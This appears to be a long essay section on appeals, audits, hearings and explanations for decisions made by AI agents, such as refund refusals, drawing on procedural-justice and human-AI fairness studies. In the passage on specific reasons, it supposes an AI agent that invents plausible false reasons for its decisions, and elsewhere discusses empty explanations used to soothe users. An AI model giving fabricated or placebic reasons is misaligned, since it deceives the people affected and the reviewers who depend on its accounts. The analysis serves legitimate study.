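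Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, observed that if only people with genuine complaints appeal, a judge who knows this should grant every appeal without reading it. But liars would then appeal too, and appeals would no longer separate genuine complaints from false ones. Shavell had proposed that the rules of procedure should forbid judges to treat the fact of an appeal as evidence. Schwartz replied that a judge with an appeal in front of her would have no reason to obey. Shavell answered that judges seem to respect such a norm in practice, since the teachers of civil procedure he asked thought it would be unseemly for a judge to cite the appeal as a reason. A retailer could go further and mix appealed files with randomly chosen ones, so that its reviewers couldn't tell who had complained, at least when the customer had sent nothing new.

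### Errors corrected and errors created

Real appeals never sort people perfectly, so it helps to work out how good the sorting has to be. Suppose an agent makes *N* refusals and a share *e* of them are wrong. Wrongly refused people appeal at rate *a*, and reviewers reverse their refusals with probability *s*. That corrects *N·e·a·s* errors. Rightly refused people appeal at rate *b*, and reviewers reverse their refusals with probability *f*. Each of those reversals creates an error, because the retailer now pays someone it owes nothing. The net number of errors removed is

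*N*[*e·a·s* − (1 − *e*)·*b·f*].

Suppose 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong. If 20 per cent of the wrongly refused customers appeal and 5 per cent of the other 900 do, reviewers receive 20 appeals against wrong refusals and 45 against right ones. Wrong refusals then make up 31 per cent of the reviewers' cases, about three times their share of all refusals. A careful reviewer who reverses 80 per cent of the wrong refusals and 10 per cent of the right ones overturns about 32 per cent of the decisions she reviews. On average, she corrects 16 errors and creates 4.5, a net gain of 11.5. But 84 of the 100 wrong refusals still stand, 80 of them because the customer never appealed.

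Now suppose a lenient reviewer takes over and reverses 90 per cent of the wrong refusals and 40 per cent of the right ones. She corrects 18 errors and creates 18, so the net gain is zero, even though the overturn rate rises to about 55 per cent, which might make the appeals process look more effective. This assumes that the same people appeal as before. But an appeal is now worth €72 to a liar instead of €18, so more liars would probably appeal, and appeals would then do more harm than good.

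The table adds two cases with the same appeal rates. In one, a worse agent gets 30 per cent of its refusals wrong, and a stubborn reviewer reverses 20 per cent of the wrong refusals and 2 per cent of the right ones. In the other, a better agent gets 2 per cent of its refusals wrong, and the careful reviewer handles the appeals.

| Per 1,000 refusals | Wrong refusals | Appeals | Errors corrected | Errors created | Net gain | Overturn rate | Wrong refusals left standing |
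|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 100 | 65 | 16 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 32% | 84 |
| Lenient reviewer | 100 | 65 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 55% | 82 |
| Worse agent, stubborn reviewer | 300 | 95 | 12 | 0.7 | 11.3 | 13% | 288 |
| Better agent, careful reviewer | 20 | 53 | 3.2 | 4.9 | −1.7 | 15% | 16.8 |

The worse agent makes fifteen times as many wrong refusals as the better one, but their overturn rates are nearly the same. So an overturn rate on its own measures neither how often an agent is wrong nor how much good its appeals process does. The Reddit experiment shows the same thing with real people. Moderators granted 11 per cent of the appeals made in the usual way and 32 per cent of those that came with a completed form, because weaker appeals had dropped out.

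The number of reversals is more useful than the rate, but it can only show that a platform is doing badly. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, treats a platform's reversals as a minimum count of its errors. In its example, a platform aims to be wrong in no more than 3 per cent of its removals, takes down a million posts, and then reverses 47,000 of those decisions. It has missed its target, regardless of who chose to appeal, unless more than 36 per cent of the reversals didn't correct real errors. A low count doesn't show that a platform is doing well, because the platform can lower the count by granting fewer appeals without making fewer errors.

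Rearranging the formula shows when an appeals process does more good than harm:

(*a*/*b*) × (*s*/*f*) > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

The left side is how many times more likely wrongly refused people are to appeal than correctly refused people, multiplied by how many times more likely reviewers are to side with them. The right side is the number of correct refusals for every wrong one. With the careful reviewer, the left side is 4 × 8 = 32 and the right side is 9. With the lenient reviewer, both sides are 9.

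The formula also shows that doubling the number of appeals would help more than perfecting the reviewer. A perfect reviewer, who reversed every wrong refusal and no right ones, would correct only 20 errors, because only 20 wrongly refused customers appeal. If the retailer kept its careful reviewer and made appealing so easy that wrongly and rightly refused customers both appealed twice as often, the net gain would be 23, though the reviewer would have twice as many cases to read.

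Counting a wrong refusal and a wrong refund as equally bad, as these sums do, is a moral judgement that people could dispute. An honest customer who is wrongly refused loses €180 and is treated as a cheat, while a wrong refund costs a large company €180. If the refusal is counted as twice as bad, even the lenient reviewer does some good. The benefit of review must also be weighed against the cost of the reviewers' time. The careful reviewer reads 65 files to remove 11.5 errors, so if her time costs €10 per file, the retailer spends about €57 for every error she removes.

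With the careful reviewer and these appeal rates, appeals create more errors than they correct once the agent gets fewer than about 3 per cent of its refusals wrong. On the instrumental view, the case for appeals therefore disappears as agents improve, unless reviewers also get better at telling wrong refusals from right ones.

People don't seem to value an appeal only for the errors it corrects. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems, which wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. Some of the systems let rejected applicants have a person look at their application again. If job seekers valued this only for correcting errors, and it corrected a constant share of them, it should have been worth about three times as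 much to them at 30 per cent as at 10 per cent. Instead, it made them about 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system, and this effect varied by less than 3 points across the error rates. They did care about errors, since cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent made them 29 points more likely to choose a system.

This is good evidence against a purely instrumental account of what people want. But nobody told the applicants how well the second look worked, and they may have supposed that a company with a bad system would also review its decisions badly. It is weaker evidence about what an appeal is worth, because an instrumentalist can say that the applicants were wrong to value an appeal just as much when it had fewer errors to correct.

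### Errors that never happen

An appeals process can also prevent errors, which a count of corrected errors leaves out. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models a decision-maker who would like to depart from the correct decision and can foresee when someone will appeal. Suppose the retailer owes the shopper €180 but would rather pay less. An appeal would certainly get her the full amount but cost her €30 in time and trouble, leaving her with €150. She will accept any offer of €150 or more, so the retailer offers €150 instead of nothing. If an appeal cost her only €5, the retailer would have to offer €175. She doesn't appeal in either case. A lack of appeals may therefore mean that the process is very effective, or that customers have given up on it.

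Shavell applies the argument to companies as well as courts. A supervisor who decides on promotions, for example, may behave better if employees can complain to his boss. But an AI agent has no salary or reputation to protect, so appeals will improve its first decisions only if the company changes the agent in response to them. The company could instead take less care over the agent because it expects appeals to catch the mistakes.

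The discipline is weaker still if only one side can appeal. People who contest their Social Security benefits, one of Shavell's examples, will challenge an award that is too low but not one that is too high. Similarly, a thief won't appeal when the agent approves his refund. The retailer therefore learns nothing from appeals about the refunds it pays by mistake, and a company that tries to reduce appeals may end up with an agent that pays too readily.

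### Decisions without a correct answer

This arithmetic works only if each decision is either right or wrong, as it is when the question is whether a box was empty. But informed people may never agree on whether four claims in six months amount to abuse, or whether a joke about a religion is hateful. If there is no fact about which decisions are wrong, then *e*, *s* and *f* have no values, and the instrumental view can't be used to work out what an appeal is worth.

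The usual reply is to measure decisions against the decision-maker's own policy. Agarwal and colleagues count a removal as wrong if it is inconsistent with the platform's policy, but note that this doesn't make it wrong in any wider sense. This measure is often enough. People who disagree about whether a platform should ban hateful jokes can still agree that its rule doesn't cover a particular joke.

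But the company chooses the policy. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that organisations that decide by algorithm have reasons to put their own benefit ahead of the public's, and can use secrecy to hide it. A retailer with a harsh enough policy would make almost no errors by its own standard, and its appeals process would uphold unfair refusals.

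An instrumentalist could instead count a decision as correct if a slower and more thorough review would reach the same result. This standard doesn't help when thorough reviewers disagree, since an appeal may then only replace one defensible decision with another. Any reason to offer an appeal in those cases has to be something other than correcting errors, such as the importance of being heard. The instrumental view therefore justifies appeals in most refund disputes but may not justify them in much of content moderation.

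### Appeals or random audits

If accuracy is all that matters, appeals should be compared with other ways of achieving it. The obvious alternative is a random audit, in which staff recheck a sample of decisions whether or not anyone has complained. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a study of American government agencies, calls quality assurance of this general kind the leading academic response to the limits of individual hearings.

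Suppose the careful reviewer, who read 65 appeals, reads 65 randomly chosen refusals instead. About 6.5 of them will be wrong, and she will correct 5.2. She will also reverse about 5.9 correct refusals, so the retailer's decisions will become slightly less accurate. To correct as many errors as she did on appeal, she would have to read 200 randomly chosen refusals. Appeals do better because customers have already done some of the searching for her. Shavell describes appeals as monitoring "from below by an informed party" and random checks as monitoring from above by an uninformed one.

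He doesn't conclude that appeals are always better. In his model, random audits with a large enough penalty lead the decision-maker to make exactly the correct decision, whereas the threat of appeal doesn't deter errors too small to be worth appealing. Audits can also reach the 84 customers whose wrong refusals still stood after the appeals, and examine refunds as well as refusals. Because the sample is random, an audit can estimate how often the agent is wrong, which appeals can't do. That estimate may be more valuable than the corrections themselves, since an agent applies the same faulty rule to everyone, and changing the rule could prevent hundreds of errors at once.

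Audits can do any of this only if they are done honestly. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputed claims for veterans' benefits, used to have some of its best lawyers do an extra check on a random 5 per cent of its cases before it issued the decisions. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used records of nearly 600,000 cases to compare those cases with the rest, and found that the check had no appreciable effect on later appeals or reversals. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that the board was meanwhile telling Congress that 91 to 95 per cent of its decisions were accurate. Yet when veterans appealed decisions that had passed the check, nearly three-quarters of the cases came back to the agency.

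Veterans with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that three-quarters of the decisions that passed were wrong. Ho and colleagues think the check failed by design, because finding errors would have lowered the accuracy figure that the board wanted to report. Their study is a reason to be wary of audits that an organisation runs on itself, and a retailer auditing its own agent would have the same temptation. But the veterans' appeals were slow. A disputed claim took an average of seven years to settle, and some veterans died waiting.

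Even an honest audit will miss some errors, however large its sample, because the evidence of them isn't in the files. A careful auditor who reads the shopper's file may well agree with the agent, because the file doesn't include the recall notices she has, which explain her earlier claims. If half of the 100 wrong refusals look right on paper, an auditor who reread all 1,000 files would find at most 50 of them.

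Freiesleben and colleagues argue for this reason that people who contest a decision should be able to add information about themselves, although they accept that dealing with it could be expensive. New information also complicates the count of errors. Agarwal and colleagues leave out reversals that depend on new evidence, because these don't show that the platform misjudged the evidence it had. That makes sense for grading an agent, but these reversals may be the most valuable ones for someone who wants to know whether customers get the refunds they are due, because rereading the original evidence would not have produced them.

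Customers can lie about facts that only they know. A dishonest customer can describe an empty box as vividly as an honest one, and a reviewer who believes both is the lenient reviewer, whose reversals achieve nothing on balance. The new facts improve accuracy only if the reviewer can check them, as she can with a recall notice. A retailer could try to collect them without an appeals process by having its auditors phone customers for their side of the story, but those calls would amount to a hearing.

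## The view that appeals can make people accept wrong decisions

A retailer that phones customers for their side of the story may find errors that aren't apparent from its files. Customers may also complain less after the call, even when the retailer has corrected nothing. Sceptics about appeals worry about this second effect, because if a hearing makes people more willing to accept a decision, right or wrong, an organisation can provide the hearing and leave the errors in place.

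The worry is much older than AI. In 1952 the sociologist Erving Goffman described how, after con artists take the money of a victim, or "mark", one of them stays behind to console him so that he goes home quietly. Goffman called this "cooling the mark out" and thought it happened throughout ordinary life. MacCoun (2005) recounts in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* that one of Goffman's examples was the complaint department of a retail store.

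### False consciousness

Researchers on procedural fairness call this problem "false consciousness", a Marxist term for workers' ignorance of how capitalism really works. The modern concern is that authorities can use respect, dignity and voice as an easy way to distract people from unfair results.

Cohen raised this concern in 1985 about companies that invite employees to take part in decisions. Employers and employees have conflicting interests, so an employer may offer a little participation to win loyalty while keeping control of what the employees wanted to influence. Haney extended the charge to American law in a 1991 essay, "Let them Eat Due Process", arguing that a preoccupation with procedure keeps the country from confronting large inequalities. In 1993 Fox accused psychologists of contributing to the problem by assuming that authorities ought to have more legitimacy. He thought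 the main use of legitimacy was to get people to comply.

MacCoun adds two stories. In the first, lawyers had agreed on a settlement without their clients present, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared she would refuse it because she wanted a judge to hear her first. So the judge staged a hearing. He put on his robe, had her take the witness stand in an otherwise empty courtroom, and listened to her account. She then accepted the settlement. In the second, an insurance executive asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings between customers and claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

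The judge's conduct is hard to assess, because the settlement may have been good. The executive's request is more troubling, because it was for a way to reduce disputes, apparently regardless of whether the adjusters' decisions were accurate.

Tyler and Lind, whose work supplied much of the evidence that people value fair treatment, acknowledged this danger. Tyler and McGraw argued in 1986 that people learn from their culture to look for opportunities to speak rather than for actual control. Tyler has also said that his theory describes when people defer to authorities and does not address whether they should. That is a reasonable limit for a psychologist to set, but a company that wants to reduce complaints can use the theory without considering whether people should defer.

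### The argument in steps

The sceptics' case is easier to assess as a series of steps:

1. A hearing makes people more willing to accept a decision, even one that goes against them.
2. People often can't check whether a decision was correct, so they judge it partly by how the decision-maker treated them.
3. An organisation can provide the parts of a hearing that people see without the parts that correct errors.
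4. The visible parts are often cheaper, and the organisation may gain from leaving errors alone.
5. People who accept a wrong decision stop challenging it.
6. So an organisation can use hearings to leave more wrong decisions standing than would stand without them.

Evidence from real disputes, as well as laboratory studies, supports the first step. Lind and others studied litigants in American federal courts who could either accept an arbitrator's award or insist on a trial. Their choice was more closely related to how fair they thought the procedure was than to the size of the award (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.20). This is a correlation, so it can't establish that fair treatment caused people to accept the award.

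For the second step, sceptics can draw on Lind and van den Bos's fairness heuristic theory, which holds that people constantly have to depend on others whose motives they can't see. When they don't know whether an outcome is fair, they judge it by the fairness of the procedure. A rejected job applicant, for example, can judge the decision by little except how the employer treated him. In experiments, having a voice made less difference to people who knew what others had received.

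For the third step, sceptics can cite Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment, in which students valued speaking even after the decision was final. The researchers warned that letting people speak would be even more likely to make an unfair procedure seem fair if the decision-maker hid that speaking had no effect.

There is also some evidence that acceptance saves organisations money. Lind and colleagues interviewed 996 people who had lost their jobs and found that how the employer treated them at the end was the strongest correlate of whether they filed a claim for wrongful termination, ahead of how much money they expected to get from it. They estimated that employers could save $13,200 per dismissal by making sure that workers saw their treatment as honest and respectful. Because the saving depends on what workers perceive, an employer with something to hide would have as much financial reason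 to create that impression as an honest one.

The sixth step is the weakest. If the retailer offered no appeal, every wrong refusal would stand unless customers got their money back some other way, such as by asking their banks to reverse the payment. An appeals process can leave more errors in place only if it keeps customers from using these alternatives. Suppose 10 of 100 wrongly refused customers would have recovered their money through their banks, and a sham appeal that never reverses anything placates five of those 10, who then don't ask their banks. Then 95 wrong refusals stand instead of 90. The careful reviewer in the earlier example corrected 16 errors, so her customers would be better off overall even if her courtesy kept all 10 from going to their banks. The argument counts only against appeals that correct very little.

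The first three steps are enough to support a more modest conclusion. If hearings increase acceptance whether or not they correct anything, people's acceptance of an agent's decisions after a hearing is poor evidence that the decisions are right.

### A human who barely looks

The most direct evidence about AI comes from *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm but had the final say. Participants thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia had found the same in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. The difference disappeared when a human had the final say over the algorithm, even when the human did very little checking.

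The Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025) summarised an earlier version of the research for a seminar. In that version, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to assess one of three kinds of court: a "robot court" with no human oversight, a human court with no algorithm, or a hybrid court in which an algorithm assisted a human judge. They also varied whether the judge in the human and hybrid courts reviewed the case thoroughly or briefly. Even a brief review closed the gap completely.

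This result led the researchers to worry about human-washing. If a judge's glance makes a procedure seem as fair as careful study does, a court that wants to look fair has no reason to have judges study cases carefully. The same would be true of a retailer that had an employee click "uphold" on each of its agent's refusals.

The human's reassuring effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. Perhaps adding a human judge does less for people who have less faith in human judges. That is speculative, and surveys that MacCoun cites found that racial groups in the United States held similar views of the courts, though not of the police. Whatever the reason, an average rating can hide a group of people whom nominal oversight doesn't satisfy.

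The experiments partly support the sceptics. They show that perceived fairness can depend little on how carefully a human reviews the case. The claim that a brief review would also make people accept bad decisions is an inference, which is why Chen and colleagues describe human-washing as a risk. The participants were also evaluating courts from the outside, and a person facing prison might care much more about how long the judge spent on the file. The human in these experiments reviewed the algorithm's recommendation before the decision, without anyone requesting a review, so the findings concern human oversight more directly than appeals.

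Other studies agree that adding a human helps, but disagree about whether the amount of human involvement matters. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, told 264 participants different things about who had made a legal decision. Participants rated AI judges as less fair than human judges, and hybrid judges about the same as human ones. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, used stories about predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Their participants rated a machine with little human involvement about the same as a human acting alone, which is consistent with the worry about human-washing. But they gave the highest ratings to a machine with a lot of human involvement, so they did distinguish between a token human and an active one.

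Human-washing also requires that the human fails to correct the machine, and judges don't seem to approve its advice automatically. *Man and machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on AI advice in criminal courts and finds that the advice had modest effects, or none, on decisions about pretrial release and sentencing. A judge who mostly ignores the algorithm isn't a front for it, though her decisions may be flawed in other ways. But judges have unusual independence and status, and an employee who reviews refunds all day for a company that wants fewer of them has much less of both.

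The agent's own explanations could make such an employee's work worse. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, had 218 people evaluate six job applicants with the help of an algorithm's scores. Three scores were accurate and three were 40 per cent too low. Half the participants also saw explanations of the scores. People moved away from the inaccurate scores, but those who saw explanations moved less. When the scores were accurate, the explanations made little difference. A reviewer who first reads the agent's fluent reasons for refusing the shopper may therefore be less likely to notice that the parcel weight is wrong.

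### Reasons with nothing in them

An organisation can save even more by offering only an explanation. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and her colleagues approached people at a library's photocopier and asked to go first. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed if she gave no reason, and 94 per cent agreed if she said she was in a rush. But 93 per cent agreed if she said she had to make copies, which told them nothing they didn't already know. Psychologists call this kind of explanation "placebic". When she had 20 pages to copy, the placebic reason worked no better than giving none.

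Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the idea with a meal-planning app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch anyway. Some participants saw explanations of how the app had calculated its advice. Others saw empty, or "placebic", explanations, such as that the algorithm needed these details because they were necessary for the algorithm. The rest saw none. The two groups with explanations reported similar levels of trust, generally higher than the group without. Four of the ten people in each of those two groups chose the salad, and none of the ten without explanations did. These results are only suggestive, because the groups were small and all the participants had a background in IT. The researchers quote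 the computer scientist Adrian Weller, who worried that a company might use an "empty explanation as a psychological tool to soothe users".

A much larger experiment is closer to the shopper's situation. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany official letters about a daycare place, a transfer between centres for asylum seekers and admission to a master's course. The decision in each case was the same for everyone, but the reasons given differed. In the daycare case, some people read only that the authority couldn't offer the child a place. Others also read that the authority allocates places under "the applicable regulations", as any authority would be expected to do. This added sentence raised fairness ratings by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale when an official had signed the letter and by 0.30 when the decision was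 automated.

More informative reasons did better. Letters that explained the general criteria and gave a specific reason, such as that the chosen daycare centres were full, raised ratings by 0.82 points for officials' decisions and 1.22 points for automated ones. So people weren't responding only to the form of an explanation. In the admissions case, however, when an official had signed the letter, the empty reason did as well as a specific one and better than a statement of the university's actual rule.

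The readers couldn't check whether the daycare centres were full, so a specific reason would presumably have raised their ratings just as much if it had been false. Their ratings of how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant also had a correlation of 0.88, which suggests they barely separated the two. An AI agent can produce a specific, plausible reason for anything it does, so people's preference for specific reasons gives them little protection against an agent that invents its reasons.

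But false or empty explanations don't always persuade people. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to decide whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with an AI's prediction to help them. Some people also saw "bogus explanations", which sounded plausible but didn't reflect how the AI had reached its prediction. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation. Participants tended to trust their own intuition, and a bad explanation gives someone who already has an opinion something to disagree with. People may find it easier to trust their intuition about a pop song than about a credit score.

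### Correct decisions that seem unfair

Perceived fairness can also be too low. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed people a series of loan applicants with assessments of whether each would repay. They told some participants that a statistical model had made the assessments and others that a human analyst had. They made the assessments either unbiased or biased against women. The numbers and outcomes were otherwise identical, but participants thought the model's assessments were less accurate and less fair. They judged an unbiased model about as harshly as a biased human.

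A lender that relied on these ratings could replace an unbiased model with a biased analyst and believe its decisions were no worse. The difference in ratings appeared after participants had seen just one mistake, and it grew when the mistakes were biased.

Poor explanations can have a similar effect. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image classification experiment in which people significantly underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. The participants had also seen the system's actual results, which were better evidence of its accuracy than the explanations were.

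This complicates the sceptics' case, because if people start out too suspicious of an accurate agent, a hearing that makes them less suspicious may bring their beliefs closer to the truth. In the earlier table, the agent correctly refuses the customer whose headphones are in the cupboard, but she feels cheated by its one-line reply. A courteous appeal that persuades her she wasn't cheated does not deceive her. The same appeal misleads the customer whose box was empty, because the agent was wrong to refuse her.

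### Whether people see through a sham

Defenders of hearings reply that people notice when nobody is listening, and that a sham hearing can leave them angrier than no hearing would, as in Folger's frustration effect. An organisation that used sham hearings to win acceptance would then make people less willing to accept its decisions.

How much a customer can notice depends on what she knows. Suppose she thinks that one retailer in ten runs a sham that upholds every refusal, while the other nine employ the careful reviewer, who reverses 80 per cent of wrong refusals. She knows that her box was empty, and she loses her appeal. The probability that she is dealing with a sham rises from 10 per cent to

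0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 36 per cent.

Someone with the same suspicions may be unable to tell whether the decision against him was right. The careful reviewer upholds about 68 per cent of all the refusals that reach her, so he should expect to lose even if the process is honest. When he does lose, his estimate that the appeal is a sham rises only to 14 per cent. A sham is therefore fairly risky to run where people know the facts of their own cases, as in most refund disputes, and much safer where they don't, as in hiring or credit.

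MacCoun describes an experiment by Skitka and Houston with a similar result. People judged the verdict in an ambiguous criminal case partly by whether the defendant had received due process. But when they had independent evidence that he was innocent, they thought his conviction was unfair, however fair the trial had been.

MacCoun doubts that the matter is so simple, because litigants surely feel strongly about the right verdict in their own cases, yet those who lose still respond to fair treatment. Some are probably wrong about their cases, and others may be sure of the facts but not of the law. The shopper could know that her box was empty and still come to believe, after a kind and thorough-sounding letter, that the retailer couldn't have decided otherwise.

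### What acceptance is worth

Another reply is that perceived fairness is valuable in itself, so people benefit when an organisation provides it. In the 1980s, New Jersey sent smaller claims over car accidents to arbitration, which offered simple, non-binding hearings. Officials hoped to save the courts' time. But the share of cases that ended in private settlements fell from 92 to 45 per cent, because so many people wanted the hearing. Litigants told researchers they cared more about giving their side of the story than about winning or keeping costs down.

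It would be condescending to call all these people dupes, but according to the surveys, they also valued having their cases decided on the merits. If that is part of what people want from a hearing, a sham hearing gives them less than they think, because nobody has properly decided their case.

Psychologists sometimes defend acceptance as a healthy response to things people can't change, which makes sense for a flight that has already left. The defense is weak when a retailer could still return a customer's €180.

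A better defence is that most decisions may be correct. Take the agent that gets 100 of its 1,000 refusals wrong. If a hearing persuades one customer in five to accept a refusal she would otherwise have kept disputing, 180 people accept correct refusals and 20 accept wrong ones. The 180 stop spending time on claims they ought to lose, while the 20 give up a total of €3,600. People will disagree about whether this trade-off is good, but it is much easier to defend if the reviewer first made a serious attempt to find those 20 errors.

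Some scholars who value perceived legitimacy still rank it below "moral credibility", which depends on whether people think a criminal justice system's results are just. *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice*, a 2012 law review article, concludes that a system that can pursue only one of the two should choose moral credibility. But moral credibility also depends on what people believe, and they can be as mistaken about results as about procedures.

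### Varying correctness and procedure separately

The usual objection to claims of false consciousness is that they sound arrogant, because scholars are telling ordinary people that they have misunderstood their own lives. MacCoun answers that researchers can check whether people's beliefs about a procedure match what it does, without imposing their own idea of justice. For instance, they can check whether people who think that speaking helped their case are right. Hildreth and colleagues found such a mismatch among students competing for a prize. Those who argued for their ideas became more confident of winning, although their chances as a group were no better.

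The question about appeals calls for an experiment that varies two things independently: whether the decision is correct, and whether the person gets a hearing. Let *A* be the share of people who accept a decision. The figure of interest is

[*A*(correct, hearing) − *A*(correct, no hearing)] − [*A*(wrong, hearing) − *A*(wrong, no hearing)].

Without a hearing, 50 per cent of people might accept correct refusals and 30 per cent might accept wrong ones. If a hearing raises these figures to 70 and 50 per cent, both have risen by 20 points, so the result is zero. The hearing has made people more accepting but no better at telling right decisions from wrong ones. If the figures become 70 and 30 per cent, the result is 20 points, and the hearing has increased acceptance only of correct refusals. A negative result would be the sceptics' worst case, because the hearing would have increased acceptance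 of wrong refusals more than of correct ones.

Researchers could test this with a paid task that has an answer key, such as transcribing receipts. An AI agent would reject some correct transcriptions and some faulty ones, and workers would lose the payment for any that were rejected. Some of these workers would get no hearing, some a hearing that couldn't change the decision, and some a real one. Half of each group would see the answer key. The researchers would also need to count the decisions that real hearings reversed, because comparing only the decisions that stood would leave out the main advantage of a real hearing over a sham one.

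Tyler, Huo and Lind found that people choosing a procedure beforehand wanted the one that would get them the best outcome, while people looking back judged it by how well they had been treated. A satisfaction survey sent after an appeal measures only the later judgement. To learn whether the workers would knowingly have settled for the sham hearing, researchers could ask them which kind they would choose before they knew whether the agent had rejected their work.

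Existing studies have used parts of this design. Skitka and Houston varied the fairness of a trial and what people knew about the defendant's innocence, but their court was human and their participants were observers. Hunsicker and colleagues varied accuracy and explanations, but their participants made decisions about other people. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient, which they attributed to a human or an AI. Because the researchers knew which way each score was wrong, they could measure how well the experts corrected it instead of asking how fair the marking seemed. The students, who would have had to decide whether to appeal, took no part in the experiment.

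## Whether hearings, appeals and explanations make automated decisions seem fairer

Most researchers on this question describe an automated decision to people, vary whether the person it affects can speak, appeal or get an explanation, and ask how fair it all seems. The descriptions rarely make clear whether the decision was correct, so these experiments can measure only perceived fairness. The results conflict. A hearing made decisions seem slightly fairer in a 2022 experiment, and an appeal made a refused loan seem a good deal fairer in one from 2023. But in a 2020 experiment on social media, no form of appeal made any difference.

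### A hearing before a machine

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen and colleagues told people about a man who loses his case. In their first experiment, which 1,710 Americans took in September 2020, he wanted bail, a lighter sentence for manslaughter, or a refund from an online shop for a $2,500 camera that he said had a smudged lens. Either a human or an algorithm decided the case, and the story described both as highly competent.

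In half the stories, John had a hearing before the decision. When an algorithm was deciding, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and participants read that the algorithm could judge his credibility and emotions from them. The researchers also varied what they called interpretability. Half the participants read that anyone could use a flowchart to follow the reasoning and work out how much each factor counted, while the rest read that the process was too complex to describe in simple terms.

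The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story. Its 5,086 participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. Replacing the human with an algorithm lowered the average rating by 0.578 points. A hearing raised it by 0.287 and interpretability by 0.295. These gains total 0.582, almost exactly the size of the loss. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". They found no reliable difference between an algorithm with both a hearing and interpretability and a human with neither.

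That comparison is generous to the algorithm, since humans can hold hearings too. These are the average ratings implied by the study's regression coefficients:

| | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| **Human decides** | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| **Algorithm decides** | 4.08 | 4.30 |

An algorithm that held a hearing was still rated less fair than a human who didn't hold one. Hearings and explanations can make up for this gap only if the human alternative has no time to listen or explain. That may be realistic in customer service, because a retailer that could never afford to have staff hear every complaint can have an AI agent do it.

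The effects are also small. A gain of 0.287 points is about a sixth of a standard deviation. But about a fifth of the participants misremembered whether John had had a hearing, which would have made the measured effect smaller. If people's ratings depended on what they thought they had read, and everyone had remembered correctly, a hearing would have raised ratings by closer to half a point.

Chen and colleagues ran their second experiment partly to test whether a hearing improves ratings of an algorithm less than ratings of a human. In the first experiment, a hearing had raised ratings of the human by 0.47 points and of the algorithm by only 0.13. In the second, the increases were 0.36 and 0.23. The gap between human and algorithm was not statistically significant in either experiment, and the researchers concluded that they had no evidence that people find a hearing before a machine meaningless.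 That is fair, but the algorithm gained less both times. The average gap, weighted by precision, is about 0.17 points with a standard error of 0.09, which is borderline significant. So a hearing before a machine seems to help, but it may well help less than a hearing before a person.

The refund story is closest to the shopper's case. It got the lowest ratings of the three, although its stakes were by far the lowest. Participants gave the procedure an average of 3.18 without a hearing and 3.64 with one, both below the middle of the scale. They thought it was fairer for a court to give John the longest possible sentence than for an arbitrator to refuse him a refund for a camera. This may be because the shop's terms forced him into arbitration, or participants may have believed him about the smudge.

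### Why the algorithm seemed less fair

Chen and colleagues also asked participants how often the decision-maker would be right, whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments. They then estimated how much of the gap between human and algorithm each answer could explain. Perceived accuracy accounted for 29.3 per cent of the gap, thoroughness for 27.3 per cent, understanding for 12.0 per cent, and voice for 2.0 per cent.

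The low figure for voice concerns only the difference between the algorithm and the human. Voice could matter a great deal and still explain none of that difference if participants thought John had about the same chance to speak to either of them.

The doubts about accuracy are more surprising, because the story had told participants that the algorithm predicted risk very accurately, just as it had told others about the judge. They apparently didn't believe it. But the percentages assume, roughly, that no unmeasured factor affected both how fair people found the procedure and how they answered the other questions. Chen and colleagues call this assumption strong and cannot verify it. For example, a general dislike of machines might lead someone to rate the algorithm lower on every question.

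### An appeal after the decision

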